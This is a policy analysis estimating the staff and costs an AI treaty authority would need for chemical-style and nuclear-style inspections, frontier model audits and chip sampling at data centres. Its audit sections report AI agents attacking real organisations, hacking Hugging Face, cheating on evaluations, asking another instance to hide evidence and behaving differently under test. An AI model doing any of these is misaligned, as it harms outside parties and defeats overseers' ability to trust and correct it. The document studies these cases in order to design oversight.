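| India: AI Safety Institute | ₹204.6m over five years for all work on safe and trusted AI (official); institute's share unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Universities and research institutions |
| China: no single body | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | State research institutes, laboratories, universities and the internet regulator |

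## How much inspection nuclear and chemical inspectorates get from their staff

An inspector at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) spends about 34 days a year on inspections. An inspector at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, probably spends around 50. An AI treaty authority would therefore hire far too few people if it assumed that each inspector could spend 200 working days a year on site visits.

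### Chemical inspections

The OPCW carried out 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them at industrial and other declared sites that work with chemicals for permitted purposes (OPCW, 2025). These 200 took 2,223 inspector days, an average of about 11 each. Inspections averaged 21 inspector days at sites handling the most toxic chemicals and eight at ordinary chemical plants. Inspections of old and abandoned weapons, along with non-routine missions, brought the year's total to 3,530 inspector days.

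For 2025 the OPCW (2024) planned 471 posts, of which 103 were for inspectors and 44 for staff who support inspections. Another 64 were for staff who process declarations, plan industry inspections, run the laboratory and investigate chemical attacks. The budget for these 211 posts was €33.9m, up from €32.8m in 2024.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Field days per inspector | 3,530 ÷ 103 | 34 |
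| Verification cost per inspector | €33.9m ÷ 103 | €329,000 |
| Verification cost per field day | €32.8m ÷ 3,530 | €9,300 |
| Cost of an average industry inspection | 11.1 × €9,300 | €103,000 |
| Other verification staff per inspector | 108 ÷ 103 | 1.0 |
| All other OPCW staff per inspector | 368 ÷ 103 | 3.6 |

The figure for field days is from 2024 and the figure for posts is from 2025, so the first result assumes that the number of inspectors barely changed and that the OPCW had filled every post. If a tenth of the posts were vacant, each inspector would have spent 38 days in the field.

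Training takes up some of the remaining time. The OPCW counted 2,341 training days in 2024, or 23 per inspector if inspectors were the only trainees. New inspectors train for 12 weeks before they start. Travel, preparation and reports also take time, and the OPCW has to keep people in reserve. Inspectors practised for a challenge inspection in 2024, although no state requested one.

The pandemic explains little of the low figure. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year until 2019. Returning to that level would take 41 more inspections, which at 11 days each would add only about four field days per inspector. Member states have approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to the OPCW (2025). The 2026 budget is €82.9m, including €33.2m for verification. The 2027 plan may have changed, because the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*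 lists a further decision on the 2027 draft budget in October 2026.

In March 2026 the director-general warned that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries could prevent the OPCW from completing its 2026 plan (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). Late payments by member states had also forced the organisation to draw €3m from its reserves in 2025. An AI inspectorate that depended on yearly contributions could also run short of money when members paid late.

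The right ratio of support staff to technical staff depends on who counts as technical. The OPCW's two verification programmes have 168 professional posts and 43 clerical and assistant posts, or 0.26 support posts per professional post. If everyone else at the OPCW counts as support, the ratio is 1.8. A national authority's ratio would probably fall between these figures, since it would need few of the OPCW's 29 language staff and could use its ministry's payroll office. It might still need many of the roles filled by the OPCW's 44 confidentiality and security staff, because AI developers have valuable secrets.

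An average chemical industry inspection costs about $122,000 at $1.18 to the euro. CAISI's budget request implies $2.75m for each extra testing report, which is an overestimate but would pay for 22 such inspections. The difference is too large for chemical inspection to be a good guide to the cost of model audits.

### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA visits its sites much more often. In 2023 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites and spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA reports similar numbers of activities and sites for 2024, in 190 states.

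The IAEA has very roughly 250 to 300 inspectors, who each spend 47 to 56 calendar days a year in the field. These include weekends, and probably travel and rest days too, so the number of working days may be close to the OPCW's 34. The regular safeguards budget is around €150m a year, or €500,000 to €600,000 per inspector and about €10,700 per field day. The inspector numbers and the budget are approximate, but the cost per field day is close enough to the OPCW's €9,300 to suggest that €10,000 is a reasonable round figure for an international inspectorate. The IAEA's budget also covers cameras, seals and laboratories, which partly replace visits.

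The two organisations differ most in how much time they spend on each site. The IAEA spends about 11 field days per site per year. The OPCW spends 0.4, because each year it visits only 4 per cent of the 5,072 industrial sites open to inspection. At the 2024 rate, an ordinary chemical plant could expect an inspection about once every 32 years. For an AI treaty, the choice between these approaches would change the number of inspectors needed by a factor of about 25, far more than any plausible improvement in their productivity would.

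Frequent inspections make sense when a violation could quickly become dangerous. The IAEA (2026) aims to detect within one month if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. A developer could complete a large training run between two yearly visits, so a treaty on training would need either more frequent visits or instruments that record what happens between visits.

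### The cost of investigating a suspected breach

Non-routine missions took 820 of the OPCW's inspector days in 2024, nearly a quarter of the total. Syria accounts for much of this work. Since 2014 the OPCW has raised 26 problems with Syria's declarations and resolved seven. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the country's weapons programme, and inspectors visited only 20 of them in the year from March 2025. In January 2026 the new Syrian authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents.

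The OPCW's team for identifying those responsible for chemical attacks has seven posts. The team investigated one helicopter attack from March 2024 to December 2025, while also working on other cases. If that investigation took a quarter of the team's time, it required about 640 person-days, so the 500 person-days assumed for a breach investigation in the earlier staffing example may be too low.

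### National authorities

Governments rarely publish staff numbers for their chemical weapons authorities, so workload is the best available guide to their size. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025 the authority hosted five OPCW inspections and issued licences to 11 organisations.

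This is probably work for three or four people, not counting support staff:

| Task | Assumed effort | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations from 350 organisations | 1.5 days each | 525 |
| Five inspections, about 56 inspector days at OPCW averages | One day of escorting and one of preparation per inspector day | 112 |
| 11 licences | 5 days each | 55 |
| Total | | 692 |

At 200 working days a year, 692 person-days is the work of about 3.5 people. The effort figures are guesses, but doubling them all gives only seven people. The number of inspections also varies a lot from year to year, with the UK receiving one in 2022 and ten in 2024.

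China, at the other end of the scale, has the world's largest chemical industry and received its 500th industry inspection in November 2024, an average of about 18 a year since 1997. By the same arithmetic, escorting the inspectors would occupy only two full-time people, but collecting the declarations must take many more. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that several ministries coordinate the work centrally and local bodies also take part, so a headcount of the central office would miss many of the people involved.

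By July 2025, 192 of the treaty's 193 members had named an authority, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). But 27 members had either not passed a law to apply the treaty or not told the OPCW about one, and only nine of those 27 answered its yearly questionnaire. A few states blamed limited staff, turnover and a lack of technical expertise for their difficulty in reporting.

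Missed deadlines are another sign of strain. In 2024, 26 of the 102 states that declared their past activities did so late. Three of the roughly two dozen states with plans to declare for the most toxic chemicals were late with their 2026 plans, according to the OPCW (2026). Late declarations can have causes other than a staff shortage, so these numbers don't show how many authorities are too small. But they suggest that perhaps one state in five has trouble with declarations, the simplest part of the job, nearly three decades after the treaty took effect.

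The OPCW tries to help by pairing authorities from different countries. In 2024, for example, officials from India and Kenya visited each other, as did officials from Malaysia and Sri Lanka. The OPCW also trained 60 people from 26 states to prepare declarations and escort inspectors.

### Why these inspections are cheap

OPCW inspectors choose from a list of sites that member states supply and mostly keep up to date, so they spend little time searching for sites. Large AI data centres would suit this approach because they stay in one place and use a lot of electricity. Errors in the list would still waste some visits, as in 2024, when three OPCW inspections went to plants that turned out not to qualify.

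AI chips are harder to track than the buildings that house them, because owners can sell and move the chips. The OPCW has a similar problem with traded chemicals, so it compares the exporting state's declaration with the importing state's. Of 807 transfers above the declaration threshold in 2023, 567 showed discrepancies. Most of these probably have innocent explanations, but someone has to follow them up. A chip register that relied on reports from buyers and sellers would also need staff to follow up discrepancies.

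An AI model is a set of files that a developer can copy to another country in hours, so inspectors can only visit the hardware that stores or runs it.

Nuclear and chemical inspectors can also measure what they are looking for. They can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and they can test for the traces that chemical weapons leave. In January 2026 an OPCW team went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had removed them a month earlier. At a scrapyard, the team found parts that may have come from the cylinders. It also took samples from empty storage containers at the base, which a laboratory could test for residues.

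Sampling and analysis lower the cost of chemical inspections less than one might expect, because only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 used them. In the others, inspectors could compare the plant and its records with the declaration, though the possibility of sampling still makes a false declaration riskier.

Inspectors could count AI chips and check their serial numbers, but a chip that has trained a banned model looks the same as one that has only answered customers' questions. The evidence of its use is in logs, which the operator controls unless the treaty provides for independent monitoring. A digital fingerprint can show with little computation that two copies of a model are identical, but no comparable test measures how dangerous a model is, so testers have to look for each dangerous ability and may miss one.

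Standard procedures also save time. The OPCW uses report templates and an electronic inspection tool, and in 2024 it combined inspections on 54 trips to reduce travel. Madden, an IAEA safeguards evaluator, points out in *Viewpoint* that nuclear plants can be easier to inspect if their designers plan for it. Data centres could also be designed for easier inspection. Many use the same few types of chip, so one procedure might serve dozens of sites, although engineers would have to revise it for each new generation of hardware.

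Model audits would be much harder to standardise than checks of a chemical plant against its declaration. The work is closer to research, because a model with a new ability needs a new test, and staff must work out whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or a flaw in their method.

### Productive days for the later estimates

D, the number of productive days per person in the staffing formula, has to be different for site visits and office work.

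For site visits, D is 35 to 50 field days a year. The lower end comes from the OPCW and the upper end from the rough IAEA figure. This range already allows for travel, preparation, reports, training and time in reserve, so the workload should include only days on site. National staff who visit domestic data centres would travel less than international inspectors, so their figure should be closer to 50, or even exceed it.

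For office work, such as testing models or checking declarations, D is 150 to 200 days, and the workload includes preparation and reports. A year has 260 weekdays, and subtracting 40 for leave and public holidays and 23 for training, at the OPCW's rate, leaves 197. The lower end of the range allows for sickness, standby duty and the time it takes to train replacements.

With these ranges, the small authority in the earlier example would need 9 to 12 staff instead of 6. Its ten data centre inspections require 15 days each on site, or 150 in total, which would take three to four people instead of one. Its four model audits still require 600 person-days, or three to four people. The remaining staff would be support, with one support person for every two technical staff.

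## The effort needed to audit a frontier model

An audit of one frontier model probably takes between 150 and 600 person-days of technical work. Computing could cost from a few thousand dollars to more than a million. These figures are rough because evaluators rarely publish how many people worked on an audit or for how long. With 12 to 30 models to audit each year, an authority would need between 5 and 120 technical staff.

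### Access and secure computing

Auditors and the developer first have to agree on what the auditors may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they almost always do this through confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Test periods rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. A team of five could do 100 person-days of work in that time.

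OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of June 2026, and a version without guardrails (METR, 2026). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and let METR read the model's raw reasoning, which is the text it produces while working through a problem.

Even a legal right of access like the EU's would not prevent technical delays. Brundage and colleagues mention software faults that appear only after hours of testing, tight limits on how fast evaluators can query a model, and updates during the test that invalidate earlier results.

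The authority would also need secure computers. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the AI agents being tested had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do. A treaty auditor would also want to test models without their filters, and would need isolated networks and staff to monitor the tests.

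### What the tests cost to run

A basic set of tests is cheap to run. In one comparison, the AI Security Institute gave models 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If every attempt reached the limit, the set would use 875 million tokens. Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* lists that model's price as $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices, the tests would cost between about $4,400 and $26,000.

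But 2.5 million tokens is too few to find out what the newest models can do. In July 2026 AISI warned that tests with low token budgets can understate cyber risk (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). AISI's *More compute, more capability* presents the evidence.

Evaluators usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens. AISI instead raised the limit in steps and recorded how performance changed on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and health care. Its analysis of how many tokens a hacking task requires covers 78 tasks and 11 frontier models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

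About 8 per cent of the hacking tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also calculated each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had previously estimated, using the 2.5 million limit, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. With the 50 million limit, the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper.

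Allowing a model more tokens improves its results on some tests but not others. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results in software engineering by about 25 per cent, but on a health care test every model stopped improving within its usual limit. The gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. An auditor may therefore need large token budgets for hacking tests but not for tests of whether a model gives dangerous biological advice.

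According to AISI, an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that would take a person an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. The table shows the most that 350 attempts, five at each of 70 tasks, could cost at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The lower cost assumes that all the tokens are input, and the higher that they are all output.

| Token limit per attempt | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
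| 2.5 million | 875 million | $4,400 to $26,000 |
| 50 million | 17.5 billion | $88,000 to $525,000 |
| 1 billion | 350 billion | $1.75m to $10.5m |

An auditor could save money by using the 50 million limit only for tasks the model failed at the 2.5 million limit. If it failed 21 of the 70, both rounds together would cost $31,000 to $184,000, about a third of the cost of running all 70 at the higher limit. AISI is also looking for the smallest budget at which a model stops improving, and for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

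Developers might bear these costs. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and companies supply the access and tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A treaty could require every developer to supply them, though developers might then try to limit how much testing the auditors could do.

### Transcripts, safeguards and records

Test scores can be badly wrong if nobody checks how the model got them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

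METR measures the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A treaty auditor could hardly rely on scores from a developer under suspicion.

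Checking safeguards also takes skilled people. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks (15 person-days) attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

The best evidence on reviewing a developer's records comes from an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If all three were there every day, they spent 18 person-days. They concentrated on about one week of the agents' activity, so reviewing the records of a whole training run would probably take much longer.

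The auditors then have to write a report that protects the developer's secrets. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this review did not change any conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. A treaty authority could let developers correct mistakes and point out secrets, but it could not let them veto findings.

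### Four levels of assurance

The work an audit takes depends heavily on how far the auditors trust the developer. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, some private documents | Undeclared models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
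| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, computing records, staff interviews | Undeclared training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware tests and short-notice site inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

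The paper estimated in January 2026 that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be by the middle of the year. It estimated that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy states that expect each other to cheat. Several audit teams would work independently, with full access to the company. Computers would keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed, and the chips would produce evidence of what they had run. Auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, make unannounced visits, and offer rewards to employees who revealed hidden computing power. Other specialists would try to defeat the monitoring itself. Governments would probably have to take part, because some of the information would be secret and a private auditor could not enforce a treaty.

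Several million dollars a year seems too little to fund several independent teams and continuous monitoring. At AISI's spending of about $440,000 per staff member, $5m would pay for 11 people.

A treaty authority might not need to audit every model at AAL-4. If separate checks on chips could reveal undeclared training, its model auditors could work at AAL-2 and concentrate on declared models.

### Person-days per audit

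Dividing the cost estimates for AAL-1 and AAL-2 by the cost of a person-day gives an estimate of staff time. The Institute for Progress assumed $350,000 a year per employee in its model of a larger CAISI, and the figure for AISI is $440,000. At 200 working days a year, a person-day costs $1,750 to $2,200. An AAL-1 audit would then take about 140 to 340 person-days and an AAL-2 audit at least 450 to 570. The 150 and 300 person-days in the earlier staffing example both fall within the AAL-1 range.

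The table divides a small and a large audit into steps:

| Step | Small audit (person-days) | Large audit (person-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating access | 5 | 20 |
| Setting up secure computing | 10 | 40 |
| Running capability tests | 40 | 120 |
| Drawing out the model's full ability | 20 | 80 |
| Reading transcripts | 25 | 100 |
| Checking safeguards | 15 | 60 |
| Reviewing the developer's records | 20 | 120 |
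| Writing up | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 600 |

In the small audit, the figures for safeguards and records are close to METR's 15 and 18 person-days. The other figures are guesses, chosen to give totals near the ranges above. Records take six times as long in the large audit as in the small one, because the auditors would check the developer's account of how it trained the model instead of accepting it.

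### How many models there are to audit

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed certain amounts of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. They projected the growth of computing power for AI and assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

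| Training compute | Models by end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ calculations | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Over 10²⁶ calculations | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals. These are running totals, so the middle forecasts imply 32 new models over 10²⁵ in 2026, including 17 over 10²⁶. A fixed threshold would bring in more models every year. If a treaty covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest, about 15 new ones would qualify in 2026 (range 6 to 29), and roughly as many in each of the next two years.

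Epoch AI, a research group, has identified 33 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a list that runs to the middle of 2025. This is close to the midpoint of Kumar and Manning's forecasts of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. But Epoch had already counted about 30 when they published their forecast in April 2025, so the match is weak evidence that they were right. Epoch estimated that two of the models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly fewer than the forecast implied, though it could not estimate the training compute of several of the most advanced models.

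Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models over 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 in its middle scenario, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. Its other two scenarios have 10 and 80.

Recent releases suggest that 15 frontier models a year is a realistic rough estimate. AISI's hacking data alone include 11 models from a single year. In 2025 METR published evaluations of four sets of new OpenAI models: GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic's Opus series went from version 4.5 to 5.5 in less than a year, with at least two versions in between. If three leading developers each released four models a year, auditors would have 12 to examine.

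The number also depends on what counts as a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) covers three models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, which an authority could audit together or separately. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, although the extra training could add dangerous abilities.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would add to the work. On the AI Security Institute's narrow hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four or five months earlier. Both forecasts also leave out models that developers never release.

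### A low and a high example

In the low example, three developers release four models each. Four of the 12 are new enough to need a small audit, and the other eight are updates that take 40 person-days each. METR similarly judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max largely as a small advance on GPT-5, which it had already evaluated. In the high example, 30 models each receive a large audit.

| | Low example | High example |
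|---|---|---|
| Full audits | 4 at 150 person-days | 30 at 600 person-days |
| Reviews of updates | 8 at 40 person-days | None |
| Total per year | 920 person-days | 18,000 person-days |
| Productive days per person | 200 | 150 |
| Technical staff | 5 | 120 |
| Support staff per technical employee | 0.5 | 1 |
| All staff | 7 | 240 |

The high example would take more technical staff than AISI has. Almost any government could staff the low one, but its auditors would have to trust developers who described an update as minor. A reasonable middle case would be fifteen models a year at 300 person-days each, which comes to 4,500 person-days, or 23 to 30 technical staff.

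Computing would add to the cost. An audit with three sets of tests, each costing as much as the hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, would cost $260,000 to $1.6m in tokens. Fifteen such audits would cost at most $4m to $24m a year.

Staffing for AAL-3 or AAL-4 would depend more on the number of developers than on the number of models, because those auditors would stay with a developer all year. At 11 people per developer, eight developers would need about 90.

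### AI agents as auditors

AI agents could do much of this work, and evaluators already use them for some of it. METR (2025) had AI read through GPT-5's reasoning. The three investigators at OpenAI relied so much on AI to analyse what had happened that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called their work a "slop-vestigation", according to Semafor. Models that can do 14 hours of skilled hacking work can probably also write new tests, run them and look for signs of cheating.

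A large audit would take 250 person-days instead of 600 if AI agents did 80 per cent of the work of testing capabilities, drawing out the model's full ability and reading transcripts, and half of the work on secure computing, records and the report. The high example would then need 50 technical staff instead of 120. These shares are guesses, and even if they were right, the authority might not cut its staff that far. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower costs, but note that auditors may spend the savings on more computing as the risks grow.

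The best agents come from the companies under inspection, which is a serious objection to using them in audits. A developer could change or withdraw the model that the inspectors use, or train it to overlook certain problems. The model might also overlook problems without anyone's instruction. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which a model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An authority should therefore not rely on a model to audit itself.

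Using a rival company's model would avoid this, but would expose one developer's secrets to another unless the authority could run the model on its own computers. Open-weight models are easier to run privately, and can do much of the routine work despite a gap of four or five months. They could still contain hidden faults, and American inspectors may not trust a Chinese model or the reverse. The authority could have models from different countries examine the same evidence and ask its staff to settle disagreements. That would take more computing power, but fewer people than doing all the work by hand.

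Models that behave differently when they recognise a test are a harder problem. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in. A model could hide an ability or behave unusually well until the auditors had left. Human testers have the same problem, and using agents to run thousands more tests would not solve it if the model recognised them all as tests.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says testing before release cannot determine whether this has happened, and that auditors would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A treaty authority would then have to spend more time on records, interviews and monitoring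 inside the company. AI agents would probably save less work on these tasks than they do in testing.

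## The effort needed to verify frontier computing power

One visit a year to each of the 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks would take roughly 70 to 100 inspectors. Four visits a year would take 280 to 400, and keeping one inspector on duty around the clock at every site would take about 540. These estimates cover only sites that states declare, not the search for hidden chips. Satellites would help little with that search if the treaty banned fairly small training runs.

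### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would need to establish that a state's declared chips are where it says they are, that it has no large hidden stock, and that its chips are used only for permitted work.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets out rules that would make the first two checks possible. Each state would give an international organisation the locations, specifications and unique identifiers of its most advanced AI chips, and would declare the machines that make them. The most powerful chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, and storage or disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Inspectors would look for "many" chips in undeclared places and accept missing a few, so their workload depends heavily on the number set as the threshold for "many".

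### The data centres

The 99 sites have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. The five largest sites are all in the United States:

| Site | Owner | Users | Power for computing | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
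| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The data on users come from a separate list by Epoch AI. When one company owns the chips and another uses them, inspectors could compare the two companies' declarations of those chips, though these rental deals are often secret.

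Texas has 15 of the tracked sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. Epoch AI has also tracked sites in China, Malaysia, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and Portugal, and Globaia (2026), which republishes its data, lists others in Norway and Australia. Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

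The tracked sites are only part of what a treaty would cover. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that they hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Many of the untracked sites are probably smaller than 100 MW. If they averaged 50 MW and had similar chips, there would be about 370 of them, bringing the total to about 470 sites. Across the interval, the total ranges from about 180 to 830.

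Any register would also go out of date quickly. Total AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows how suddenly a site can grow. The estimate for Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses, rose from 25,100 chips to 125,600 on 31 October 2026, and the estimate for Abilene rose by 100,800 the next day. If a state declared its chips once a year, even an honest declaration could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips before the next one.

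### What the proposals would have inspectors do

The idea of checking a sample of AI chips goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to verify rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Developers would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced those weights. Inspectors could later retrieve snapshots and compare them with the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large stock outside the system. The scheme would not apply to consumer devices and is meant to keep models and data confidential.

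*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of checks, so that if one failed, another might still reveal a breach. One layer uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report published by the Oxford Martin School, compares several possible agreements. It makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, so that its conclusions do not depend on either turning out well.

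The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would need the most people at first. It says remote monitoring could work in theory, but until the tools mature, states would probably have to accept permanent inspectors or switch off their chips.

None of these proposals is a staffing plan, so the number of inspectors has to be estimated from the tasks, starting with how many chips they would check.

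### How many chips to check

Suppose that a share f of the declared chips is in breach, because someone has removed them or tampered with them. A chip picked at random is in order with probability 1 − f. If inspectors check n chips, the probability that all of them are in order is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of checks needed for a chosen chance of detection:

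n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

For a 95 per cent chance, n is close to 3 divided by f:

| Share of chips in breach | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 28 |
| 1% | about 298 |
| 0.1% | about 2,994 |

The total number of chips does not appear in the formula. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 298 checks are enough whether the site has 40,000 chips or 400,000. (The formula assumes a large stock. With only 1,000 chips, about 260 checks would do.)

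The total number of chips does matter if inspectors want to detect a fixed number of missing chips. Detecting that 4,000 of 400,000 chips are missing takes 298 checks. If the site doubles to 800,000 chips and 4,000 are still missing, the missing share falls to 0.5 per cent and the number of checks rises to 598.

The formula also assumes that inspectors choose the chips at random and that every check works. If the inspectors' checks detect only half of the tampered chips, they need to examine about twice as many chips. They also can't save time by checking every chip in a few racks. Nvidia's large server racks hold 72 chips each, so four racks contain 288, nearly the required sample. But if the operator had removed 1 per cent of its racks, the chance that at least one of those four was missing would be only 4 per cent.

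Splitting the sample over the year has a similar drawback. Four visits with 75 checks each give a 95 per cent chance of finding a 1 per cent breach that lasts all year. If a developer diverted the chips for only three months, inspectors would visit just once in that time and have a 53 per cent chance of finding the breach.

### How large a breach matters

The number of chips needed for a banned training run is the nearest equivalent to the nuclear inspectors' "significant quantity". Epoch AI rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, an H100-equivalent chip would perform about 6.2 × 10²¹ calculations in 90 days.

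The table applies this to three possible treaty limits. The power estimate uses the tracked sites' average of about 1.05 million H100e per gigawatt, from the September data that Globaia republishes. At that ratio, the 99 sites now hold about 16.5 million H100e. The last column shows how many checks across all the sites would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of enough chips for one run.

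| Limit on training compute | H100e needed for 90 days | Power needed | Checks across the 99 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ calculations | 1,600 | 1.5 MW | about 30,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 15 MW | about 3,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 150 MW | about 300 |

A developer could instead use a quarter as many chips for a year, and inspectors would then need four times as many checks. The number of checks also grows 2.6-fold if the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold in a year and the limit stays the same.

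Checking 298 chips at each of the 99 sites would take about 29,500 checks, close to the number needed for the strictest limit in the table. To meet that limit, though, inspectors would have to spread the checks in proportion to each site's computing power, so Abilene would get about 1,900 and small sites far fewer than 298.

### Person-days for one site

Epoch AI estimates that one large site, Stargate Abilene, has 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips, which provide about three-quarters of its computing power. If the rest comes from slightly older chips with a similar rating, the site has about 400,000 chips in 5,600 racks.

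To check a chip, inspectors would have to find the right server, read the chip's identifier, compare it with the register and look for tampering. If a pair of inspectors needs 15 minutes per chip and works six hours a day inside the halls, each inspector averages 12 chips a day. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, inspectors also analyse the chips' activity logs to see whether the chips are being used as declared. They would probably want to trace the cables between racks as well, because these determine how many chips can train a model together.

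| Work during one visit (person-days) | Abilene, 1% breach | Abilene, 0.1% breach | Average site, 1% breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting racks | 10 | 10 | 2 |
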